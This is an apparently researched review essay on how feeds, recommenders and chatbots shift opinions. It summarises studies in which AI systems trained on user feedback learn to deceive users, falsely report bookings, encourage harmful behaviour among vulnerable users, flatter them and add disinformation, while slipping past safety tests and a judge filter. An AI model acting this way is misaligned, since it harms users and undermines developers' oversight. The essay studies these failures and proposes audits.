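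Later studies used language models to make the matching easier, but mostly measured people's opinions of the advertisements. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) tested AI-written iPhone advertisements aimed at different personalities. When the message was designed for extraverts, people one standard deviation higher in extraversion said they would pay $33 more for the phone, though nobody had to buy one. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), British participants rated the persuasiveness of ten political advertisements. To support this method, the paper cites a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. That link is real but loose, and people who intend to vote for a candidate may not do so.

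A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), reports that people still preferred advertisements matched to their personality after being warned about the targeting. If this also holds outside surveys, warning users will not be enough to protect them. These studies make it plausible that personality matching helps somewhat, but they give no reliable figure for how many purchases or votes it adds.

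### Switching a feed's algorithm on or off

Feeds reach people far more often than any single advertisement. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved tens of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political posts, but the academics detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

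Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that also included posts from accounts they didn't follow. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, and about 85 per cent said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

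About three quarters of participants were already using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, so the study contained two experiments. The first covered the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed and compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed. The second covered the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed and compared those who left it with those who stayed. The table gives the differences in standard deviations. For the three political topics, a positive number means a more conservative or pro-Kremlin position.

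| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 25 per cent called the investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The difference is about one person in 18, much more than the one voter in 200 imagined earlier, although these are survey answers and not votes.

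On this evidence, the feed made some people more conservative on particular issues, but it did not change party loyalty, life satisfaction or affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The shifts in opinion seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

The size of the shift is uncertain. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21. By the rule of 16, an unadjusted test needs about 1,100 people per group to detect an effect of 0.12, and this experiment had about 600. Adjusting for people's earlier answers made the test more sensitive, but the winner's curse may still have inflated the result. The estimate for switching off is more precise because it comes from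 three times as many people. Its range for the same index is about −0.03 to +0.06, which rules out a reversal as large as the original shift.

### The accounts people went on following

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm has lasting effects because it introduces people to new accounts. Users who follow an account they found in the algorithmic feed will still see its posts if they later switch to the chronological feed.

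Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had more conservative posts (17.1 per cent against 14.6 per cent), slightly more liberal posts (33.0 against 32.0), and more posts from political activists (27.3 against 21.5), but far fewer from news organizations (11.3 against 26.7).

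Among people who switched the algorithm on and shared their account names, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account, against 8.0 per cent of those who did not switch. After the seven weeks, the researchers also looked at the chronological feeds these users would have seen if they had switched back. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This result came from a small sample, but it fits the explanation well.

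It may also explain the result from Facebook and Instagram. Users had spent years with algorithmic feeds before the experiment, so they already followed many of the accounts that the algorithm promoted. Three months of chronological order changed the mix of posts without removing those accounts from users' feeds. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, because both found that switching an algorithm off had little effect on people's politics, and only the X study tested switching one on.

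The conclusion that the algorithm's effects persist depends on comparing two different kinds of user, because nobody in the X experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for these differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a wish for control. A more direct test would switch the algorithm on for some weeks, switch it off, and see whether people's opinions return to where they started.

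### Reranking posts and rewriting them

Researchers can also change one feature of a feed and leave the rest alone, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X in a study published in *Science* in 2025. Over ten days before the 2024 election, a browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 volunteers, moving posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. X's own algorithm had not changed such feelings in seven weeks, perhaps because it changes many things at once and some of the effects may cancel out. The researchers chose the hostile posts because they expected them to matter, so the experiment shows that deliberately chosen content can shift feelings, but not that software would learn to select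 such content by itself.

A feed can also influence readers through software that edits what other users write. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 disputed topics and told them to preserve the original meaning. The models still tended to shift the posts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. LinkedIn had offered a tool of this kind for more than two years before withdrawing it. Europa Press covered the study in *Las redes sociales impulsadas por inteligencia artificial* (July 2026).

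Tsirtsis and colleagues did not measure whether the edits changed readers' minds. They simulated it with a standard model of how opinions spread:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\,x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,y_j(t)$$

Here *x* is a person's opinion on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and λ is stubbornness, the weight that the person keeps giving to their original opinion. The rest comes from other people's posts, *y*, each with a weight *W* for that person's influence. In the simplest version, an AI tool edits every post so that it keeps a share *m* of the writer's opinion and takes the rest from a point the tool treats as neutral. If everyone is equally stubborn and total influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion equals the shift from editing everyone's original opinion once, multiplied by

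$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

Suppose average opinion is 0.40, the tool's neutral point is 0.60 and *m* is 0.9. Editing once moves the average by 0.02. If people are flexible, with λ at 0.1, the network multiplies that shift by 4.7 and average opinion ends up near 0.49. With λ at 0.5 the multiplier is 0.9, so the network slightly weakens the bias. In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter accounts, with 60 per cent of users letting AI edit their posts, the shift was as much as 8.9 times the one-off bias.

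The multiplier depends heavily on the simulations' assumptions that people who adopt the tool use it for every post and that readers keep taking the edited posts at face value. The opinion scores also come from software that estimates how confidently it can label a text "in favour", which is not the same as how strongly in favour a reader will find it. The directional edits were measured, but their effect on public opinion is a prediction that a field experiment could test.

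### Effects that short experiments miss

Seven weeks is a short time compared with the years people spend on a platform. If a feed shifted opinion by 0.01 standard deviations in seven weeks, an experimenter would need about 160,000 people per group to detect it. If the shift continued at the same pace for five years, it would reach about 0.37 standard deviations, more than any feed experiment described here has found. A short experiment cannot show whether the shift would continue like this or level off after the first few weeks, as people get used to the feed or run out of new accounts to follow.

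A longer experiment would still miss changes that affect everybody. Suppose a ranking algorithm rewards angry posts, and politicians respond by writing angrier ones. People with chronological feeds follow the same politicians and read the same angry posts. A researcher who compares them with people on the algorithmic feed may find no difference, even if the algorithm has made both groups angrier. The simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues have a similar problem, since users who never use the AI tool still read posts by people who do.

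Experiments can also overstate a feed's power. If a ranking change that helps one party reaches everyone, its opponents may change their tactics, which would shrink the advantage. An experiment on a few thousand people gives them no reason to react.

These gaps are not evidence of large hidden effects. Researchers can look for population-wide effects by assigning whole towns or regions to different feeds, or by comparing places before and after a feature arrives. Such studies need many places and, usually, the platform's cooperation. Companies can also change their algorithms during a study without telling the researchers, and critics say Facebook did so during the 2020 experiment.

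### Whether a feed was designed to have its effect

The X experiment shows that the algorithm moved some opinions to the right, but it does not show that anyone at X built it to do so. Elon Musk had bought the company less than a year before the experiment and did not endorse Trump until July 2024. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, long before Musk owned the company.

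A ranking system that rewards likes and replies will promote whatever posts earn them. In the X experiment, the average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggested that engaging political posts happened to be more conservative in that setting, and that the change in attitudes may have been a by-product of promoting them. The same kind of ranking might push opinion the other way on another platform or in another country.

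This explanation is plausible but unproved, because the experiment compared whole feeds and could not show which part of the software caused the difference. An owner who wanted to favour one side could also do so by changing the weights on different kinds of response, and outsiders would see much the same result. To tell whether the favouritism was deliberate, researchers would need the company's internal instructions or tests that change one part of the system at a time.

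Tsirtsis and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on "Explain this post", a feature of X that uses the language model Grok to give background on a post. They ran X's published instructions on 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. Grok's claims supported the writer's position 35 per cent of the time for the first group and more than half the time for the second. The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one by one. Without the guideline instructing Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives", the imbalance was no longer statistically significant. That guideline was responsible for most of the imbalance, but it does not mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may never have considered its effect on posts about abortion.

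## Checking whether a system has learned to manipulate without being told to

X's feed may have shifted opinions without anyone at the company intending it, and a learning system could change individual users in the same way. Software rewarded for clicks can get them by finding posts that suit a user's tastes or by changing those tastes. Changing them can bring more clicks if some users are easier to please than others, for instance because there are more posts on their favourite subject or because they click more predictably.

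### When changing the user pays

Kasirzadeh and Evans first described this problem, which they call user tampering, in 2021. Their 2023 paper, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, defines it as "learnable" if a recommender system can influence a user's later preferences and some such influence would raise the system's expected reward.

To define when a system actually "exploits" user tampering, they compare two versions of it. Engineers train the first in the ordinary way. They train the second by the same process in an imaginary world where recommendations have no effect on what users later want. Each version ends up with a policy, which is a rule that picks a recommendation for every state *s* (the record of what the user has clicked on so far). If π is the first policy and π′ the second, the system exploits user tampering when

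$$\pi(s) \neq \pi'(s)\ \text{ for at least one } s, \quad \text{where } \pi' \text{ comes from a world with } A_t \perp \theta_{t+1}$$

Here *A* is the recommendation at step *t*, θ is the user's preferences at the next step, and ⟂ means that *A* has no effect on θ. The system exploits user tampering if losing the ability to change users' preferences would change what it recommends.

Suppose a user clicks on 50 per cent of sport posts and 30 per cent of angry political posts, but seeing one political post raises the rate for political posts to 80 per cent. If the software recommends two posts, two sport posts get an average of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 clicks, and two political posts get 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. A system that maximizes total clicks therefore starts with politics, although the user initially prefers sport. If the user's preferences could not change, two political posts would get only 0.6 clicks,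 and the system would start with sport. The system exploits user tampering because its first recommendation depends on whether the user's preferences can change.

Software that optimizes only for the next click would start with sport in either world. Over two recommendations, with later rewards discounted by γ, starting with politics is better only if 0.3 + 0.8γ is more than 0.5 + 0.5γ, so γ must be above two thirds. The advantage of politics grows with the number of recommendations. Over ten, without discounting, it gets 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5 clicks, compared with 5.0 for sport.

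The definition also covers harmless cases. A music service would be tampering if it played someone their first jazz record because jazz fans listen for longer, even if the listener was grateful. The definition can't be applied directly, because it requires users whose preferences stay fixed and no real users are like that, but engineers can simulate such users.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation with a Q-learner, the simple learning program also used in the two-button experiments. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. The researchers also gave the users a weakness by making articles from the opposing side increase their chance of clicking on articles from their own.

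The Q-learner learned to exploit the weakness. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and spent the second half getting clicks on left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It used neither strategy on centrists, since nothing it showed them changed their preferences. The pattern also appeared with users who were not in its training data.

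This shows that an ordinary learning algorithm will use such a weakness if it exists, but the researchers built the weakness in. They based it loosely on a study in which exposure to opposing views made some people more polarized. The tampering also brought little benefit. A crude rule that recommended ten articles at random and then kept recommending the most-clicked source got similar total rewards, perhaps partly because its random recommendations accidentally polarized users.

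### Estimating the shift before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that a company could run before releasing a new recommender system. The company first trains a user simulator on its logs, which record the items each user saw and the one they chose. In the simulator, a neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. A formula then turns these preferences into a probability of choosing each item on offer, and training adjusts the network until the probabilities fit the recorded choices.

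Next, the company runs the new system on the simulator. The system offers some items, the simulated user picks one, and the software adds that choice to the history and estimates the user's preferences again. The company repeats this many times for many users to forecast how the new system would change their preferences.

The forecast needs a standard of comparison, since people's tastes change anyway. Carroll and colleagues use what they call "safe shifts", which are changes they are willing to trust. They try two: no change at all, and the change that would occur if the user received random recommendations. They measure the distance from a safe shift as

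$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where *x* is the item the user chose, *u* is the user's preferences under the new system and *u*^safe is what they would have been after the safe shift. Each product is the engagement that the item would get from someone with those preferences. If an angry post is worth 0.9 to the user now but would have been worth 0.2 to the same user after a safe shift, it adds 0.7 to the distance.

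A company can also train the system to keep the distance small by rewarding it for choices that would have engaged the user under their original and random-feed preferences as well as their current ones. The table shows results from a simulation in which Carroll and colleagues knew the users' true preferences.

| System | Engagement by current preferences | By original preferences | By random-feed preferences |
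|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning earned the most engagement, but it did so by pushing nearly all users towards the same tastes and showing them items they would originally have found worthless. The system that looked only one step ahead also shifted users' tastes this way, though less strongly, so shortening the horizon removes the incentive to change users but not the effect. The penalty worked, but engagement fell by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that celebrates a 0.02 per cent gain in retention would disagree.

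Those results relied on perfect knowledge of the users. When the researchers used the learned simulator instead, it still ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one, but it underestimated the damage. It estimated the unpenalized system's engagement, measured by random-feed preferences, at +2.05, but the true figure was −1.09. A company that relied on the simulator's estimates could therefore approve a system that a better simulator would have flagged. The researchers had also designed the simulated world so that manipulation would be rewarded, by making users with certain tastes more predictable.

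### Asking people which changes they want

A random feed is an odd standard for how people ought to change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that no such baseline can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that a company must know people's preferences about their own preferences (meta-preferences) to do so. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, for example. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them. A feed that taught this author to enjoy mushrooms would score badly on distance from the original preferences, even though the author would welcome the change.

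They propose that a recommender system consult its users. It could tell them what it has inferred about their tastes, let them correct it, and warn them before showing something likely to change their tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. The researchers concede that a system could then try to change users' meta-preferences. People may also be unable to judge a change in advance, and someone whose tastes have already changed may approve of the result because of the change.

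The objection is sound, but the simulator can still be useful. If it forecasts a large shift, the company has good reason to investigate, and asking users before and after is a reasonable way to do so. The penalty by itself would also suppress changes that people want.

### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings

Developers can also train chatbots on users' reactions. Meta trained AdLlama on clicks from finished tests. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) instead simulates a loop in which each new version of a model gets fresh feedback. The model talks with simulated users, who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training then makes replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely.

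The study started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the tests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also produced the simulated users' ratings in three of the four settings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini produced them in the fourth, which was about trying something harmful for the first time.

| Setting | What users rated highly | What the model learned |
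|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful temptation, such as drug use | Encouragement | To encourage the behaviour and leave out its dangers |
| A booking fails, but the user cannot see the error | Apparent success | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The conversation after a choice that felt good | To omit the risks, so that more users went ahead |
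| A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although nobody had asked for it, and then grew more extreme. In the drug and politics settings, each conversation ended after a single reply, so the model did not need to change people's preferences. It gave them what they already rated highly, which an audit that measures only shifts in preferences would miss.

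At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers then changed the first setting so that most users rewarded sound advice and a minority rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Short background descriptions implied that the minority were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in this minority, even when they made up 2 per cent of users. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

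A model can score higher by manipulating users even if only a few are vulnerable. Suppose each user gives one point for the kind of reply they favour, and 2 per cent favour replies that encourage the harmful behaviour. A model that always gives sound advice scores an average of 0.98 points, and one that always encourages the behaviour scores 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart scores the full 1.00, because mistreating the minority doesn't lower its score with the majority. On a service with 500 million users, that 2 per cent would be 10 million people.

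### Why the tests and remedies failed

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The scores often barely changed. When only 2 per cent of the training users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Test questions rarely contain the personal details that trigger the targeted behaviour. Sampling real conversations would be better, but even a random sample of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of including nobody from a 2 per cent minority.

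One attempted remedy was to keep mixing standard safety examples into the training. The model still encouraged harmful behaviour even when these examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. But its test scores improved, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was solved.

The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the model trained on them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming success and instead steered users away from booking, for instance by questioning the weather at their destination. The judge often failed to flag this as harmful. In the drug and politics settings, the judge caught most of the bad conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

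Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user.

The same behaviour emerged in models of up to 27 billion parameters from Google's Gemma-2 family. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed the simulators to give ratings that reward bad behaviour. The experiments show what training does if some users rate replies this way, but they don't measure how many real people do. Longer conversations, of up to ten exchanges, made training unstable and did not significantly increase the harm.

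### When a model cannot tell users apart

A model can target vulnerable users only if something in the conversation identifies them. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the conversation contains no such signal. The researchers used a published method for training empathetic chatbots, in which simulated users' emotional reactions serve as the reward. In the method's standard set of 500 simulated users, 24.6 per cent privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from 0 to 50 per cent.

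They then gave each trained model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half the posters to be at fault. The original model cleared 34 per cent of these at-fault posters of blame. This figure hardly changed after training without validation-seekers, but it rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers in the training set.

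The rise affected everyone, including people who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong. In the runs with 24.6 or 50 per cent validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 13 points when they made no request and by 11 when they asked for honesty. The trained models also cleared more of the blameless posters, so they still told them apart from at-fault posters as well as before. A test of that ability alone would have missed the change, as standard tests of sycophancy and empathy did.

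When users stated their goals during training, the model behaved more as it had in Williams and colleagues' experiments. At least 96 per cent of the time, it told users who wanted validation that they were not at fault, whether or not they were, and it was stricter with others. So the information a model has about its users affects who gets the bad advice. These users were simulated too, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in five of the six usable empathetic models that other developers had released. Those models differ in several ways from the models they were based on, so the comparison cannot establish that the mix of users caused the pattern.

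### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when models compete for an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between pairs of messages. The researchers then trained each model to write more like the winning messages and, in one version of the method, also to predict the audience's comments.

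The best-known result is that a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The engagement figure means that the trained Qwen model won 57.5 per cent of its contests against the untrained one, 7.5 percentage points more than an even split. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from about 17 posts to 49 if it wrote one for each of the 1,024 test articles. The model had instructions to stay truthful. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80.

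Llama's disinformation instead fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent after the same training, although its posts also became more popular. With a second simulated audience, described by traits such as age and income instead of biographies, Qwen's disinformation rose by 77.4 per cent and Llama's barely changed. Populist language in election messages and misleading claims in sales pitches rose more consistently with both audiences.

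El and Zou tested one result on real people, who compared pairs of sales pitches written by Llama. The participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, close to its success rate with the simulated audience. This suggests that simulated shoppers can predict which pitch real ones will prefer, but it does not show that real readers would reward disinformation. A simulated reader who sees only two posts cannot check either against other news, and El and Zou note that real users might punish invented facts.

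### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest real case of this kind of training going wrong is the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

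The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful by itself, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separates the causes.

OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it went ahead because of the users' response. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. They began restoring the old version the next day, and the process took about 24 hours.

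The A/B test could not have detected the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the reward. If a model has learned to win approval in a bad way, a test that counts approval will show an improvement. The company noticed within days because the flattery was obvious and reached everybody. Behaviour aimed at 2 per cent of users, as in the simulations, could have lasted much longer.

The incident confirms that thumbs-up ratings can help make a widely used model worse, but not that the model targeted vulnerable people or changed anyone's preferences. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

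### What real users reward

The simulations assume that some people give high ratings to replies that are bad for them, and there is now some direct evidence for this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude without exposing users' identities. They looked for replies that could distort someone's view of reality, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorting reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

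In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes gave the riskier reply a higher score. The ratings show what these users liked at the time, and some of them later regretted acting on such replies. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

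Researchers at Meta found a weaker tendency to prefer agreeable replies in ratings of ordinary replies (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*). They examined three collections in which people had chosen between replies. In Anthropic's collection, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other 35.5 per cent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 per cent of the time. In another, with raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 per cent. People often favoured agreement when the user was right, in which case agreeing is not a fault.

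But for moral claims that the researchers' software judged invalid, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the five-country raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. A company's choice of raters can therefore determine whether training encourages flattery. Placing a profile of the user just before the question also raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training.

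A developer can check for this pressure before training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the direction of change depends on which replies the reward favours among those the model already gives. The developer collects the model's replies to questions that contain a false belief, separates those that agree from those that correct it, and scores both groups with the reward. For light training,

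$$\text{change in agreement} \approx s \times p(1-p) \times (\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

where *p* is the share of replies that already agree, the two *r* terms are the groups' average rewards, and *s* is the strength of the training. If *p* is 0.3, the gap is 0.5 and *s* is 0.2, agreement rises by about 0.02, from 30 to 32 per cent. A model that never agrees with the false belief gives the training nothing to amplify.

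With stronger training, a few replies with very high rewards can matter more than the average, so the developer should compare the top scores as well. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that such gaps were common and that they predicted which way models drifted. They also calculated the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent the increase.

### Choosing tests for manipulation

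Several groups have built tests for manipulation, but a model's good score on one does little to predict its scores on the others. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six leading models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments, including negotiations and office-style tasks. They ranked the models by how often each manipulated in each environment, and found the rankings almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055. Instructions and incentives mattered most in some environments, and task difficulty in others.

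*CogManip* (2026) covers 15 manipulation strategies in longer conversations with 13 models. Its simulated users have built-in psychological weaknesses, but may not resist or waver as real people do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses human participants and separately measures how many of a model's replies contain at least one of eight manipulative cues and whether participants agree to take a real action. A tester needs both measurements because a model can use crude pressure that fails, or change people's behaviour without using any of the listed cues.

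### What to measure before and after release

No single test covers all the failures described above. The following list is for a developer who trains a feed or chatbot on users' reactions, and a regulator or outside auditor could ask for the same results.

Before release:

1. Compare the rewards for good and bad replies. Include replies that agree with a user's mistake, replies that correct it, and the highest-scoring few per cent of each.
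2. Report who supplied the feedback. Retrain a small copy of the system with fewer users who reward validation, or with none, and see whether its behaviour changes.
3. Send the same request from users who differ in one respect, such as how dependent they seem or what they say they want. If 3,000 conversations with one type of user contain no harmful reply, the true rate for that type is probably below 1 in 1,000.
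4. Read the conversations that earned the highest rewards in training, because they contain the cues that public tests lack. After adding a filter or a penalty, look for new tactics as well as the old ones.
5. For a recommender system, forecast how users' preferences would shift under the new version, the current version and a random feed. Then train a copy on simulated users whose preferences cannot change. If the two copies recommend different things, find out why.
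6. Test for manipulation in several kinds of task, and measure what people do as well as what the system writes.

After release:

7. In every A/B test, include an outcome that the reward does not count, such as whether the booking exists or whether users hold accurate beliefs.
8. Check results separately for groups who may be vulnerable. By the rule of 16, detecting a rise in harmful replies from 1 to 2 in 1,000 takes at least 16,000 conversations per version, so a small test will miss it.
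9. Ask users weeks later whether they are glad of what they did, and whether they welcome any change in their own tastes.
10. Keep a randomly chosen group on the old version for several months. Then move some users of the new version back to the old one, to see whether the changes in them last.
11. Write down testers' doubts before the A/B results arrive, and keep the previous version ready to restore.

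## Testing how far conversational AI can change minds

Researchers can tell a chatbot to change people's minds and measure how much their opinions shift. In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with the chatbot for several minutes and rate the statement again. Software randomly assigns some of them to a control group, which chats about something harmless instead. If average agreement rises from 50 to 63 after the persuasive conversation and from 50 to 51 in the control group, the persuasive conversation raised agreement by 12 points. The other point would have appeared anyway, perhaps because people answer slightly differently the second time.

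The researchers pay for everyone in the first group to have the persuasive conversation. The design therefore measures the effect of such a conversation, but not how often one would happen in ordinary life.

### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. They did not tell the 6,923 participants whether their persuader was human. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

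The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen members of the public to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The persuaders also included canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows effects relative to the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

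| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them. They could also reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. (The last two rows of the table come from slightly different calculations. On the same one, AI's lead shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points.)

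The AI normally sent 294 words in less than a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to send 54. The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its estimated lead was 0.0 points, with a plausible range of −1.7 to +1.6.

AI also did better than the canvassers when money was at stake. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may reveal little about real donations. The canvassers also normally work in person, so having to type may have kept them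 from using much of their skill.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later. AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

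### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

An earlier project by many of the same researchers shows which changes to a chatbot most increase its persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's original training | 1.6 |
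| Training on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Choosing replies by predicted belief change, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

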